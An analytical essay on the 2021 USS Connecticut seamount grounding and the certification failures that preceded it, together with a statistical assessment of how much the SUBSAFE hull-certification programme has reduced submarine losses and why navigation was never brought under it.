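The impact threw the officer of the deck against equipment in the control room, breaking the officer's shoulder blade. At 06:18 the helmsman pulled the control column all the way back. The officer of the deck ordered the boat to 160 feet, but the diving officer did not hear the order. Within about a minute the boat was pointing up at 31 degrees, and the diving officer announced that it was going to the surface. He seized both control columns to help. The boat had to climb without its bow planes, which the crew had retracted for high-speed running.

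The officer of the deck then ordered the engines stopped so that the boat would level off at 160 feet. That order did not reach the diving officer either, and Connecticut broke the surface. The collision had badly degraded the main sonar, and nobody raised a periscope until a minute after the boat surfaced. The sonar supervisor had known of no ships nearby. If he had been wrong, Connecticut could have hit a vessel overhead, as Greeneville hit the Ehime Maru.

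The chief of the watch, who controls the boat's tanks, tried to lighten it by pumping water out of the auxiliary tanks. He had lined up the valves correctly, but the pumps moved no water. By 06:23 the boat had almost stopped, and it began to sink again. The diving officer and the chief of the boat recommended more speed to keep it up. At 06:24, with the boat at 74 feet and going deeper, Aljilani ordered an emergency blow. The crew then prepared the boat to run on the surface.

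A minute later somebody reported a ruptured lubricating-oil line in the engine room, which could have left the boat without propulsion. An engineering officer found that the oil had come from about five gallons of cooking oil stored nearby.

At 06:30 the chief of the watch got the pumps working by moving water between auxiliary tanks, then pumped about 100,000 pounds of water overboard. The crew began a low-pressure blow at 06:41 to keep air in the main ballast tanks, as San Francisco's crew had done in 2005. One of the two pumps had a motor controller known to overheat during long use, and a sailor had orders to watch its panel whenever the pump ran. At 07:10 the controller glowed red and began to smoke. The crew cut the power and put the fire out within five minutes.

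Connecticut reached Guam on 8 October, after losing its bow dome on the way. Divers found rocks in two of the main ballast tanks, so the seamount had probably torn the tanks open. The Navy redacted the other details of the damage, except that the propulsion plant was unaffected. Cavanaugh judged the crew's response effective, and thought that a grounding at that speed and depth could have killed people or sunk the boat.

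### The injured and the repair

Eleven people reported physical injuries, although medical staff decided that one of them was not hurt. The worst injuries were the officer of the deck's fractured shoulder blade and a head wound with signs of concussion. On the way to Guam, the crew identified seven sailors who would benefit from mental health treatment. The boat's medical corpsman later told investigators that the number had grown to about 50.

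Puget Sound Naval Shipyard is repairing Connecticut during a major overhaul that began in February 2023. The Navy first expected to finish in September 2025. By July 2023 the expected completion date had slipped to early 2026, according to Defense News' *Stricken sub Connecticut returns to maintenance after dry dock upgrade* (2023). In July 2025 a Navy spokesperson gave a date of late 2026, according to TWZ's *Submarine USS Connecticut Severely Damaged In Pacific Crash To Return To Service*.

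That date has slipped too. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Heavily Damaged Submarine USS Connecticut Now Won't Return To Service Until 2027*, reported in September that the Navy was already planning the boat's retirement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国“康涅狄格”号核潜艇维修再延误预计2027年夏天重新服役* (2026), which summarises their report, gives summer 2027 as the new target and 2031 as the planned retirement date. On that schedule, Connecticut would return after nearly six years out of service, with about four years left before retirement.

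Nobody has fully explained the delays, but the small size of the class makes the work harder. The Navy repaired San Francisco with the bow of a sister boat that was about to retire, but no Seawolf-class submarine has retired, and the production line closed long ago. USS Seawolf is due to enter maintenance in May 2027 and stay there until early 2030, so the Navy may have only one of the three boats available for part of next year.

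### What the Navy knew before the boat sailed

Aljilani took command in August 2019. In July 2020 the squadron responsible for Connecticut counselled him in writing for "inadequate supervisory oversight, ineffective accountability practices, and superficial self-assessment". In February 2021 he was ordered in a second letter to address the crew's overall performance, lack of improvement and reluctance to accept feedback.

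On 14 April 2021 Connecticut struck a pier while mooring in San Diego. The crew held a safety stand-down, with training on recognising danger and basic watchkeeping. U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Final Endorsement* (2022) records that the squadron did not attend. The crew reported the accident by voice but never sent the special incident report that Navy rules require.

The squadron had also discussed removing the navigator because of documented weaknesses in his planning. Aljilani never asked for his removal, and the squadron commander decided instead to lend the boat an additional officer to run its operations. Aljilani later left that officer out of the decision to go faster.

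The approvals came close together in the weeks before the boat sailed.

| Date in 2021 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7–13 May | The squadron evaluates the crew for deployment |
| 18 May | The squadron's investigator recommends administrative or disciplinary action over the pier strike for the captain, the executive officer, the navigator, the assistant navigator and the officer of the deck that day |
| 19 May | The squadron briefs the Pacific submarine force and Task Force 74 on the boat's readiness |
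| 20 May | The squadron commander accepts the pier investigation and certifies the crew's navigation |
| 21 May | A new squadron commander takes over, and the Pacific submarine force recommends certification |
| 24 May | The commander of the Third Fleet certifies Connecticut as ready to deploy |
| 25 May | The squadron formally counsels the five men over the pier strike |
| 27 May | Connecticut deploys, ahead of schedule |
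| 24 June | The Pacific submarine force gives the pier investigation its final approval |

In his statement of 20 May, the squadron commander agreed that the pier investigation had revealed degraded standards in navigation and planning, poor seamanship and ineffective command and control, but he called the accident "an anomalous performance and not systematic failure". He wrote that he had watched the crew moor safely a week earlier and, with the evaluation complete, had "certified the safe navigation of the ship through all phases of submarine operations". The Day's *Navy finds USS Connecticut underwater grounding "preventable"* misattributes these words to the officer who investigated the pier strike.

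One good landing at a pier is weak evidence of how well a crew navigates submerged, hundreds of miles from land. The evaluation may have been better evidence, but the Navy blacked out its results. The statement also contradicted the squadron's own two letters, which described a crew that had been performing badly for most of a year. The squadron had trained the crew, evaluated it, investigated its accident and vouched for it. In SUBSAFE, the Navy divides comparable work among three offices, any of which can stop a certificate.

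Cavanaugh found that the Navy had met every requirement when it certified Connecticut, so a crew with these faults could deploy without anyone skipping a required step.

### Performing for inspectors

Connecticut's activities early in its deployment are secret, as TWZ's *The Story Of How The Submarine USS Connecticut Crashed* reports, but the released report describes a check ride, an inspection at sea partway through the deployment. On 2 August 2021, two months before the grounding, staff from the squadron and Task Force 74 examined all three watch sections. They simulated a loss of soundings, as well as yellow and red soundings, and rated the crew's response satisfactory.

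On 2 October the crew lost soundings three times and took none of the required steps. Cavanaugh concluded that the crew had "peaked to perform at standards during inspections and evaluations", and that its leaders let standards fall when no outsider was watching. He also found that the leaders had not investigated earlier errors in the navigation plans or held anyone accountable for them.

The explanation fits the contrast between the two days, but it may understate the inspectors' fault. In August they passed the drill even though they noted that the watchstanders did not fully investigate why they were getting abnormal soundings. The watch made a very similar mistake in October, when it reported a sounding that did not match the chart and never worked out why.

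Drills also leave out much of what makes the real task hard. A crew in a sounding drill knows that inspectors are aboard and that something is about to happen to the soundings. On 2 October the quartermaster had to recognise the problem himself while guiding the boat around unmarked hazards with a fathometer he did not trust. He had joined the boat on 5 May, two days before the pre-deployment evaluation, and the evaluators apparently did not examine him as quartermaster.

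Inspections are more reliable for hardware than for crews because crews can perform better when an inspector is present. Examiners therefore need evidence of how a crew behaves on ordinary nights, such as the fathometer log. The log showed the missed soundings in the early hours of 2 October. The submarine force's organisation and regulation manual, which is separate from the Submarine Operations Manual, required the assistant navigator to review the navigation logs at least once a day.

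### Blame on the boat and above it

The U.S. 7th Fleet announced on 4 November 2021 that it had removed Aljilani, his executive officer and the chief of the boat, citing loss of confidence. Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, the fleet's commander, found Aljilani guilty of dereliction of duty and of negligently hazarding a vessel. He also reprimanded the executive officer, the navigator, the officer of the deck and the assistant navigator, and removed the last three from their jobs.

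The executive officer had come off duty three hours before the boat struck and was asleep at the time, which was not an offence. Thomas punished him for his earlier work. Several of the crew told investigators that he was absent and spent little time with the other officers, and he did not regard himself as the department heads' supervisor.

Cavanaugh had focused mostly on the boat. Crew surveys had pointed to a possibly poor climate aboard and a tense relationship with the squadron's staff, but he decided neither had caused the grounding and left both out of his findings. He also thought the boat's heavy schedule had not contributed. In the 784 days between Aljilani taking command and the grounding, Connecticut had spent 527 away from its home port. Thomas accepted that the schedule had not directly caused the accident but added that it had hurt morale. He asked for a critical review of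 the certification process, including how the Navy weighs the demand to deploy a boat on time against its readiness.

In April 2022 the commander of the Pacific Fleet wrote that the squadron, the Pacific submarine force and Task Force 74 had "missed critical opportunities to identify and correct root causes of operational deficiencies". He found no misconduct or neglect, and noted that these commands had tried to correct the crew's faults. But he saw a tension between the requirement to deploy Connecticut on time and its readiness, and told leaders in doubt to find the time and resources to fix the problem or ask their superiors for them. Cavanaugh's report had blamed the boat's leaders for failing to learn from the pier strike. The fleet commander also blamed the squadron, and ordered administrative action against its former commander.

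He also looked into whether Task Force 74 had known about the pier strike before it took control of the boat. Its commander did not recall hearing about the strike, although the squadron had briefed the task force on 19 May. The fleet commander did not resolve the disagreement and counted the briefing as another missed opportunity.

In May 2022 U.S. Pacific Fleet's *U.S. Navy releases command investigation into the USS Connecticut grounding* (2022) attributed the accident to "unit-level errors and omissions". The endorsement attached to the investigation shows that officers ashore had known of the crew's weaknesses for more than a year, so that phrase fairly describes only the last day. The Navy listed 28 corrective actions, including a review of how the submarine force trains and certifies all its crews, and had completed 14 of them by then.

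Cavanaugh also recommended that the electronic chart warn crews when they approach badly surveyed water and automatically draw "stay out" areas around hazards, so that a crew would have to remove them deliberately. He asked engineers to correct the fathometer's digital display and recommended adding chart data from allies, especially where American charts are poor. His evidence included charts from Japan's navy, but the released copy does not show whether the seamount was on them.

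## Whether hull certification saved the boats

In 2008, on the 45th anniversary of Thresher's loss, Rear Admiral Thomas Eccles of NAVSEA wrote that two attack submarines, San Francisco and USS Newport News, had survived collisions at sea and returned home. He called this "testimony to the success of the SUBSAFE Program" and to the training of the crews, in a message that appears in NavSource's *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*. IFLScience's *This Is What Happened When a US Nuclear Submarine Crashed* goes further and describes San Francisco's survival as "only possible because of the SUBSAFE program".

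To survive hitting an undersea mountain and return to port, a submarine needs a hull strong enough to take the impact, shipyards that built and maintained the hull and its pipes as designed, and a blow system that still works afterwards. SUBSAFE deserves a different amount of credit for each.

### The strength of the hull

Engineers design a pressure hull to resist water pressure, which rises by about 0.44 pounds per square inch with each foot of depth. At 525 feet, where San Francisco ran aground, the water pushed on each square foot of hull with about 15 tons of force.

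Neither Sullivan nor NASA mentions a SUBSAFE requirement that a hull survive striking rock. It is unclear whether the Navy's separate structural design standards set a load for collisions. The nearest known test is for underwater shock. Thresher went through one off Key West in June 1962, according to NavSource, and after the submarine was lost the Navy made a review of such tests one of the 16 tasks of its submarine safety programme. Pipes and machinery that can withstand a shock test probably also cope better with a collision.

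A rough calculation helps explain how San Francisco's hull held. The boat had about 1 billion joules of kinetic energy at 33 knots. If the bow crumpled by 5 metres as the boat stopped, which is only a guess, then

average force = energy ÷ stopping distance = 1.0 billion joules ÷ 5 metres = 200 million newtons

At that depth, the sea was already pushing on the front of the 33-foot-wide hull with about 130 million newtons. On these figures, the impact was about one and a half times as strong as that constant load. The comparison is crude, because the sea presses evenly and a rock does not. But the sonar sphere and forward ballast tanks lay between the rock and the pressure hull, and they absorbed energy as they collapsed, much as the front of a car does. If the boat had stopped within 1 metre, the average force would have been five times as great.

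Submarines also survived severe damage without SUBSAFE's help. USS Dragonet holed and flooded its forward torpedo room in December 1944, according to a Navy damage report on ibiblio, and still came home. USS Chopper, a diesel boat from the 1940s with a test depth of 400 feet, lost electrical power off Cuba in 1969 and tipped until its bow was 1,011 feet down. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) records that Chopper returned to port under its own power, but the strain had damaged its hull so badly that the Navy retired it. Designers had evidently left a wide safety margin in some hulls long before 1963.

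### What inspection may have added

The best argument for SUBSAFE is that an impact like San Francisco's jolts every pipe joint that holds back seawater, and a jolt can break a weak joint that has held for years under steady pressure.

Weak joints were common before SUBSAFE. In the early 1970s Len Lammers supervised an overhaul of USS Plunger to bring it up to SUBSAFE standards. He recalled on NavSource that investigators had estimated the silver brazing on the main seawater pipes bonded far less than half of the circumference, and by some estimates as little as 8 per cent. Dick Vopelak, who served aboard USS Abraham Lincoln during a similar overhaul, remembered that the shipyard X-rayed every brazed joint and had to replace many. Both men were writing decades later, but their accounts fit what inspectors had found on Thresher.

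San Francisco had little lift to spare for a leak. A boat stays afloat as long as the air in its ballast tanks lifts more than the weight of the water that has come in. Dragonet displaced 2,050 tons in diving trim on the surface and 2,414 tons submerged, so its tanks could lift about 360 tons, enough to carry a flooded compartment. San Francisco's hull stayed dry, but its tanks were torn and it barely rose. If a large seawater pipe had also broken, the boat would probably have sunk.

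SUBSAFE therefore probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because San Francisco might not have leaked even if it had been built to the older standards.

### The emergency blow

SUBSAFE's contribution is easiest to see in the blow system, which the Navy redesigned after Thresher. Vopelak described a system that sends air from the high-pressure banks straight into the ballast tanks through large pipes, with separate switches for the forward and aft groups. Lammers said the shorter pipe runs kept ice from forming. The early installations had problems. When USS Trigger tried its new system in 1964, the boat surfaced with a roll of about 70 degrees, and a sailor aboard thought the test had almost sunk it.

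Having two groups of tanks mattered on San Francisco because air escaped from the damaged forward tanks but stayed in the aft ones. Stroop (2016) says in *Pride Runs Deep*, a Navy account of the boat's career, that the damage slowed the ascent. Some of the crew's wait may have been normal, though. Vopelak, the diving officer for a test blow on an undamaged boat, remembered that the depth gauge "seemed to take forever to move one foot".

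Connecticut reached the surface using its engines and planes, and the crew needed the ballast blow only to keep it there. Vopelak considered planes and propulsion the fastest way up, but SUBSAFE covers only part of that combination, since the reactor that powered the climb falls under a separate programme.

### Losses before and after 1963

The wider case for SUBSAFE rests on the Navy's record of losses. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. It had lost only one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

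He did not name the 16, and the total depends on what counts as a loss. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 075* counts at least 23 accidental submarine losses. Cox's list of publicly known major accidents includes 18 commissioned boats that sank or were wrecked while under way between 1915 and 1963, not counting those sunk by the enemy, by their own torpedoes or by friendly forces in error.

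| Cause | Boats | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | F-1 (1917), O-5 (1923), S-51 (1925), S-4 (1927), Stickleback (1959) | 5 |
| Grounding | H-1 (1920), S-36, S-27 and S-39 (1942), Darter (1944) | 5 |
| Flooding or hull failure | F-4 (1915), S-5 (1920), Squalus (1939), O-9 (1941), Thresher (1963) | 5 |
| Fire and battery explosion | Cochino (1949) | 1 |
| Unknown | R-12 (1943), S-28 (1944) | 2 |

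O-9 sank on a deep test dive, so its place in the table is an inference.

Ten of the 18 losses were collisions or groundings. Four of those were groundings during the Second World War, but six of the 12 boats lost outside the war years also hit something. SUBSAFE would not have prevented any of these ten accidents. It might have helped Stickleback, which lost power, came up in front of a destroyer escort and then flooded slowly.

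The Navy has not lost a submarine to collision or grounding since Stickleback in 1958, although its boats have continued to hit ships and undersea mountains. SUBSAFE does nothing to prevent such accidents, so either modern boats survive them better or something else has changed. This weakens the argument that SUBSAFE must have ended flooding losses, because collision and grounding losses ended at about the same time without a comparable certificate.

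Flooding losses had already become rare before SUBSAFE. After O-9, the Navy lost no boat under way to known flooding for nearly 22 years. If S-28, whose cause of loss is unknown, also flooded, the gap was still almost 19 years. It ended with the loss of Thresher, which dived much deeper than earlier boats. The Navy could fairly argue that without SUBSAFE, a fleet of such boats would have had more accidents like Thresher's.

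### What zero losses can show

A record with no losses sets a limit on how high the risk can be. Suppose every certified boat has the same chance p of sinking in any year, and that losses are independent. The chance of no losses in n boat-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it puts the 95 per cent upper bound at 3/n.

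The number of boat-years can only be estimated. *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1960-1969* gives 134 submarines in 1965, counting missile boats, and *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1990-1999* gives 126 in 1990. A recent count in *United States Navy Fleet Inventory* gives 69. At about 130 boats a year from 1966 to 1989, about 100 a year in the 1990s and 69 a year since then, the total is roughly 6,000 boat-years. The Navy brought its older boats up to SUBSAFE standards gradually, so a cautious figure for certified boats might be 4,000 boat-years.

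The upper bound on the loss rate is one in about 1,300 boat-years with 4,000 boat-years of data, and one in 2,000 with 6,000. For a fleet of 69, that would mean a loss every 19 to 29 years, so six decades without a loss does not rule out a true risk of one sinking in a generation.

The earlier record was worse. On the rough assumption that the Navy had an average of about 100 submarines between 1915 and 1963, the 18 losses came to one per 270 boat-years or so, and the five flooding losses to one per 960. At that flooding rate, the Navy should have lost four to six certified boats by now, and the chance of losing none would be between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. The improvement is almost certainly real, but it may be modest. On the cautious count, a record of no flooding losses is compatible with a flooding risk only about a quarter below the old one.

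On 21 May 2002 the research submarine USS Dolphin was on the surface off San Diego in rough seas, running its diesel engine to recharge the battery, when water came in and started fires. The crew could not stop the flooding or the fires, and all 43 people aboard abandoned the boat and survived. Somebody had shut the main hatch, which stopped the flooding, and the reviewers estimated that Dolphin had been about two minutes from losing positive buoyancy. If it had sunk, the upper bound would have been about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, nearly 60 per cent higher.

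Dolphin already had a SUBSAFE boundary before the accident. The review found that the Navy had not strictly controlled changes to the boat over more than 35 years, and that some of those changes had made it less robust. The boundary also left out the sail's special features for draining water before it reached the hull, a mistake that can go unnoticed for decades if a boat has no accidents. The Navy redrew the boundary to include them after the accident.

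The record also counts only sinkings, so it leaves out USS Miami, which never returned to service after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012. The Navy judged the repair, at more than $700 million, not worth the cost. USS Guitarro did sink, beside a pier in 1969, but it was still under construction and had not been certified.

### Other reasons the losses stopped

The boats changed after 1963, and nuclear power was the largest change. A diesel submarine needs a large opening to draw in air for its engines, and both S-5 and Squalus flooded through theirs. Dolphin, the certified boat that came closest to flooding, was also a diesel boat with its air inlet open. F-4 sank after battery acid corroded a lead lining and the hull gave way. Of the five boats in the table's flooding row, only Thresher much resembled the submarines that SUBSAFE certifies today, so the old flooding rate is a poor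 guide to how often modern boats would have flooded without the programme.

Nuclear submarines can also stay submerged for weeks, out of the way of most ships. At least two of the old collision victims, F-1 and O-5, were on the surface when they were hit.

Better steel and hull design are only part of the explanation. Thresher had the most modern hull in the fleet and still sank, probably because its pipes and air system failed. Wartime operations explain at least one of the groundings, since Darter ran aground while pursuing a Japanese cruiser. The fleet is also smaller now, which reduces the number of losses without making any one boat safer, but counting losses per boat-year corrects for that.

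The Soviet navy and its Russian successor, which ran nuclear submarines over the same decades, offer a rough comparison. At least five of their nuclear boats sank at sea, from K-8 in 1970 to Kursk in 2000, so nuclear power does not by itself keep boats afloat. Four of the five sank after fires or explosions in missile tubes, torpedoes or other equipment. Only the sinking of K-429 on a test dive in 1983 looks like the kind of accident that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. The American advantage over those fleets therefore owes at least as much to fire safety, weapons safety and training as to hull certification.

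### Loads that the crew chooses

A SUBSAFE certificate holds only for loads within the boat's design limits. Inside them, the Navy has inspected the parts and can give good reasons to expect them to hold. The certificate does not say what will happen when a boat meets a greater load, or how often that will happen. The chance that a hull fails has two parts:

chance of failure = (chance of staying within limits × chance of failing there) + (chance of going outside them × chance of failing there)

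SUBSAFE helps determine how much damage the hull can withstand. Whether the boat hits an undersea mountain, and how hard, depends largely on the speed, depth and route the crew chooses.

Two American submarines hit seamounts at speed between 2001 and 2021. With 69 boats in service, that is about one strike in 725 boat-years. On the cautious count, the clean record is consistent with a loss rate for certified boats of at most one in 1,300 boat-years. If both figures are right, up to about 56 per cent of strikes (725 ÷ 1,300) could sink the boat, so the clean record implies only that at least about 44 per cent of boats survive such a strike.

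Two survivals are weak evidence of how often such impacts sink a boat. Even if three out of four did, two boats in a row would survive about 6 per cent of the time. That is unlikely, but it is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, so the two survivals do not rule out a loss rate that high.

Navy officials did not treat the boats' survival as certain. A submarine force spokesman told Stars and Stripes that San Francisco had "amazingly" reached port on its own power (*Inspection to determine future of damaged USS San Francisco*). After Connecticut's grounding, the commander of the Pacific Fleet endorsed Cavanaugh's opinion that the boat could have sunk and called it one of the investigation's more important findings. The full extent of Connecticut's damage may not be known for some time. According to U.S. Pacific Fleet, engineers will update their first structural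 assessment about 60 days after the dry dock repairs are complete.

It also mattered that San Francisco hit the rock with its bow. If the blow had landed on the middle of the boat, away from the main ballast tanks, there would have been much less between the rock and the pressure hull. The crew did not choose the point of impact, and certification could not have guaranteed that it would be the bow.

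The crew chose the depth, which affects recovery as well as pressure. Air shrinks as the pressure around it rises. The pressure is about 17 times that at the surface at 525 feet and about 31 times at 1,000 feet, so the same air pushes out nearly twice as much water at the shallower depth. If San Francisco had hit the seamount at 1,000 feet with the same torn tanks, the blow would have produced only about half as much lift at first.

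## Why navigation and command were not brought into SUBSAFE

The Navy does not certify navigation as strictly as it certifies welds, which may seem surprising if a crew's choices largely decide whether a submarine hits a seamount, and how hard. Neither Sullivan nor Leveson explains why. Both defend SUBSAFE's narrow scope, but with fire, weapons and reactors in mind. Readers have to extend their reasons to navigation themselves, and some of those reasons apply better than others.

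The Navy may never have decided whether SUBSAFE should cover navigation and command. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear Navy, ordered his staff after Thresher sank to design a programme that would prevent another such loss. He wanted the design by June and a working programme by December. Nobody thought Thresher had hit anything, and the Navy confined the programme to what Leveson calls "the essentials".

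NAVSEA, which runs SUBSAFE, also has no authority over how the fleet operates its submarines. NASA describes NAVSEA's safety offices as serving the managers who look after each submarine and the fleet commands that operate it. NAVSEA's auditors visit the fleet to check its maintenance work. If they could also fail a captain for poor navigation, they would be judging operations, which are the fleet's responsibility.

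### The case for staying narrow

One of SUBSAFE's audit rules would make navigation awkward to audit. Leveson explains that an audit finding must rest on a clear violation of a requirement, and that auditors must label anything else an "operational improvement". The rule suits welds, which either have their test records or do not. An auditor standing behind Commander Waddle on Greeneville could have cited the periscope search as too short, because Navy procedure gave a time for it, but could not have cited the hurry that made it short.

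SUBSAFE audits also avoid judging individuals. The Navy runs them to make submarines safer, not to assign blame, and expects the shipyard or office under audit to help the auditors write an accurate report. This approach suits an inspection of records. But examining how a crew navigates means judging its officers, and a captain whose career depends on the result has much less reason to help.

The power to stop a boat lasts only as long as the Navy's leaders accept the delay and expense. In 1967, under Cold War pressure to shorten overhauls, the Chief of Naval Operations let USS Scorpion have a reduced overhaul and deferred its SUBSAFE inspections. SUBSAFE's quality rules had added to the pressure by making parts such as seawater piping scarce. Scorpion sank the next year. Leveson thinks one of its own torpedoes most likely exploded, and Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented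 the loss. The deferral therefore probably did not sink the boat, but it shows how easily an admiral could set the programme aside when it became a burden. Every requirement added to SUBSAFE would have given later admirals another reason to do the same.

Sullivan told the committee that SUBSAFE "does not spread or dilute its focus", and that sailors must have "full confidence in the safety of their submarine" before they can concentrate on operating it. On this view, the shipyards make the submarine safe so that the crew can concentrate on tasks such as navigation. The programme involves some 40,000 people, by Leveson's count. A shipyard welder can apply a lesson about Thresher's pipe joints at work, but not one about misread soundings.

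The argument from attention seems sound to me, but the one about checkable requirements is weaker. San Francisco's crew never plotted its route on a second chart, and a rule requiring someone to do so and sign for it would be at least as specific as a rule requiring someone to X-ray a weld. Connecticut's planners used a type of route that nobody had to approve, which an auditor could have discovered from the boat's software. Only part of navigation is hard to check this way, such as judging that a strange sounding is reason enough to slow down.

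Time is a more serious obstacle, because a crew makes a new plan for every voyage. San Francisco received its route only days before sailing. An independent office would have had to review the plan within those days, delay the boat, or check only a sample of plans afterward.

### The case against

*The US Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, a set of slides by Duryea, a NAVSEA admiral, gives three reasons why the submarine force spends so much on checking compliance: the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the pressures of cost and schedule are great, and "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice". These reasons also apply to navigation. Greeneville was running late, Connecticut had a deployment date to meet, and all the mistakes in the control room appear to have been honest.

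Inside the SUBSAFE boundary, the Navy also has practices that its handling of crews lacked. NAVSEA's *Engineering and Technical Oversight* (2019), a chapter of the manual for offices that supervise shipbuilders, describes a review of all of a ship's temporary departures from specification before events such as sea trials. Departures that may be acceptable individually can be dangerous in combination. The officers who certified Connecticut knew of a pier strike, two critical letters and a weak navigator, but they seem to have dealt with each separately.

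Fire safety is also outside SUBSAFE and may have suffered as a result. Vice Admiral William Houston, then commander of the submarine force, said in 2022 that the Navy had spent ten years and millions of dollars studying how to fight a fire like the one that put USS Miami out of service. *Navy readies new tools, training after Connecticut submarine collision* (Military Times, 2022) reports that his staff then built a temporary pipe system in 90 days for $10,000. The system can deliver more than 800 gallons of water a minute into a missile compartment. Houston was promoting his own staff's work, but ten years is still a long time to spend studying the problem.

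Reactor safety is also outside SUBSAFE, yet nobody accuses the Navy of neglecting it. A hazard outside SUBSAFE can still be well controlled if another strong programme covers it. The real criticism is therefore that navigation had no such programme, rather than that SUBSAFE should have been wider.

### Whether the certificate makes people careless

A strong certificate might also encourage more confidence than it justifies. A crew that trusts its hull might take less care to avoid hitting things, or admirals might take a clean record on flooding as a sign that submarines are safe in general. The idea about crews is conjecture, and investigators did not name trust in the hull as a cause of any of the six accidents. Waddle was right to trust Greeneville's emergency blow, which worked. American submarines were also hitting ships and rocks long before the certificate existed.

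The closest thing to evidence comes from people who do safety checks. Reviewers in the 1980s found complacency among SUBSAFE's own staff, and decades later Duryea's slides still listed it among the programme's greatest threats, along with "short memories". Leveson describes a Titan rocket that left a military satellite worth about $800 million in a useless orbit in 1999 because somebody had entered a filter constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Several layers of checking missed the error, and she concludes that redundancy can itself cause overconfidence.

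In both cases, people relaxed about the thing they were checking. The worry about submarine crews is that confidence in the hull will make them careless about navigation, and neither case is direct evidence on that.

There is slightly more reason to worry about headquarters. Leveson reports that people in SUBSAFE count San Francisco's grounding as a success, and she calls the programme successful "by any measure". It was successful by the measure she gives, certified boats lost, but a count of people killed in submarine accidents would include Joseph Ashley and the nine who died on the Ehime Maru. Counting the grounding as a success did not stop the Navy from rewriting its navigation rules afterwards.

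Someone with the Navy's full accident files could test whether certification made crews careless. Certified and uncertified submarines both operated for some years after 1963. If certification had this effect, the certified boats should have had more collisions and groundings per year at sea than the uncertified ones.

### How the Navy certifies a crew

The Navy starts by qualifying individual sailors for each watch station. A sailor studies, stands the watch under supervision and satisfies examiners aboard the boat. Qualification sets a minimum standard but does not guarantee a good watch. Cavanaugh found that all the key members of the watch that ran Connecticut aground were qualified for their stations.

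The crew as a whole then trains under the Fleet Response Training Plan, the Navy's cycle of training and evaluation before a deployment. For an attack submarine, the plan includes an early evaluation of combat readiness, intermediate and advanced training with a school ashore, and a final evaluation by the squadron. The school bases its training on guidance from regional commanders, the boat's recent results, lessons from other deployments and the captain's wishes. This is sensible for designing a course, but the school also assesses the crew during the training, so the captain has some influence over a test of his own boat.

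After the final evaluation, the squadron and then the submarine force make recommendations, and a fleet commander certifies the crew. The requirement can be reduced when submarines are in demand. Cavanaugh notes that a boat sent out on short notice for a specific mission may not have to complete the whole plan.

| | SUBSAFE certificate | Deployment certification |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Signed records of each job, kept for the life of the boat | Examiners' judgement of the crew in drills, plus its recent record |
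| Independence | Three offices, any of which can halt the process | The squadron trains, evaluates and recommends; its superiors review |
| Expiry | Depends on periodic inspections and on control of any work that disturbs a part | Good for a deployment, with a further inspection partway through |
| Power to refuse | NAVSEA can forbid the boat to submerge | The fleet commander can hold the boat back, but also needs it at sea |

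I think the last row matters most. Squadrons have held boats in port after poor inspections, so they can stop a boat from sailing. But the officers who make that decision also have missions to carry out, and the evidence they use can be read optimistically, unlike a missing weld record.

A single deployment certificate also has to cover both how well a crew fights and how safely it sails. In USNI News' *Submarine force changing training, acquisition to focus on warfare against sophisticated adversary* (2020), the admiral then in charge of the submarine force said that crews had lost some of their fighting edge after the Cold War, and that he had changed their preparation for deployment accordingly. This does not necessarily mean that navigation got less time.

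A submarine's crew changes faster than its steel. If sailors spend three years on a boat on average, about a sixth of a crew of 130 is replaced every six months, so a boat that passes its evaluation in May could have more than 20 new sailors aboard by November.

An expiry date helps only if somebody enforces it. According to Duryea's slides, NAVSEA audits each firm authorised to work on submarines every two years and keeps it on the list only if the results are satisfactory. When the pandemic interfered with travel, NAVSEA held its first fully remote audits to keep certifications in force, according to DVIDS's *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs*.

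The surface fleet was far less strict about its crews. In September 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June. The share had grown more than fivefold since GAO's May 2015 report. The expired certifications included some for seamanship, and more than two-thirds of them were at least five months out of date.

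GAO's figures show that the Navy could let crew certifications expire on a large scale and keep the ships sailing. That summer two destroyers based in Japan, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The figures do not prove that lapsed certifications caused the collisions, and they do not cover submarines.

### Reactor operators, software and divers

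The Navy examines some personnel almost as strictly as it examines equipment. Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy organisation in charge of nuclear propulsion, is responsible for training reactor operators as well as for the machinery. NASA reports that operators spend more than a year in classroom and hands-on training before they qualify, and then train periodically to stay proficient.

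After a long shipyard period, the crew also has to pass examinations before it may start the reactor. An old edition of the U.S. Navy's *Integrated Fleet Maintenance* schedules an examination by Naval Reactors four weeks before start-up and another reactor safeguards examination two weeks before. In the same schedule, the squadron or the submarine force certifies the crew in two phases, 35 and nine days before sea trials, alongside an audit of SUBSAFE paperwork. The Navy therefore already checks the people and the hardware together at that one point in a submarine's life.

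Naval Reactors both sets the technical requirements and verifies that people meet them, whereas SUBSAFE divides these powers. The example of Naval Reactors suggests that a certifier can be strict without such a division, provided that it is independent of the commanders who want the boat at sea.

It also shows that the Navy can certify people rigorously. It is less clear how much of the model would carry over to navigation. A reactor plant is much the same wherever the submarine goes, so examiners can rehearse most of what might go wrong with it. But the seabed differs from voyage to voyage, and its charts are sometimes wrong.

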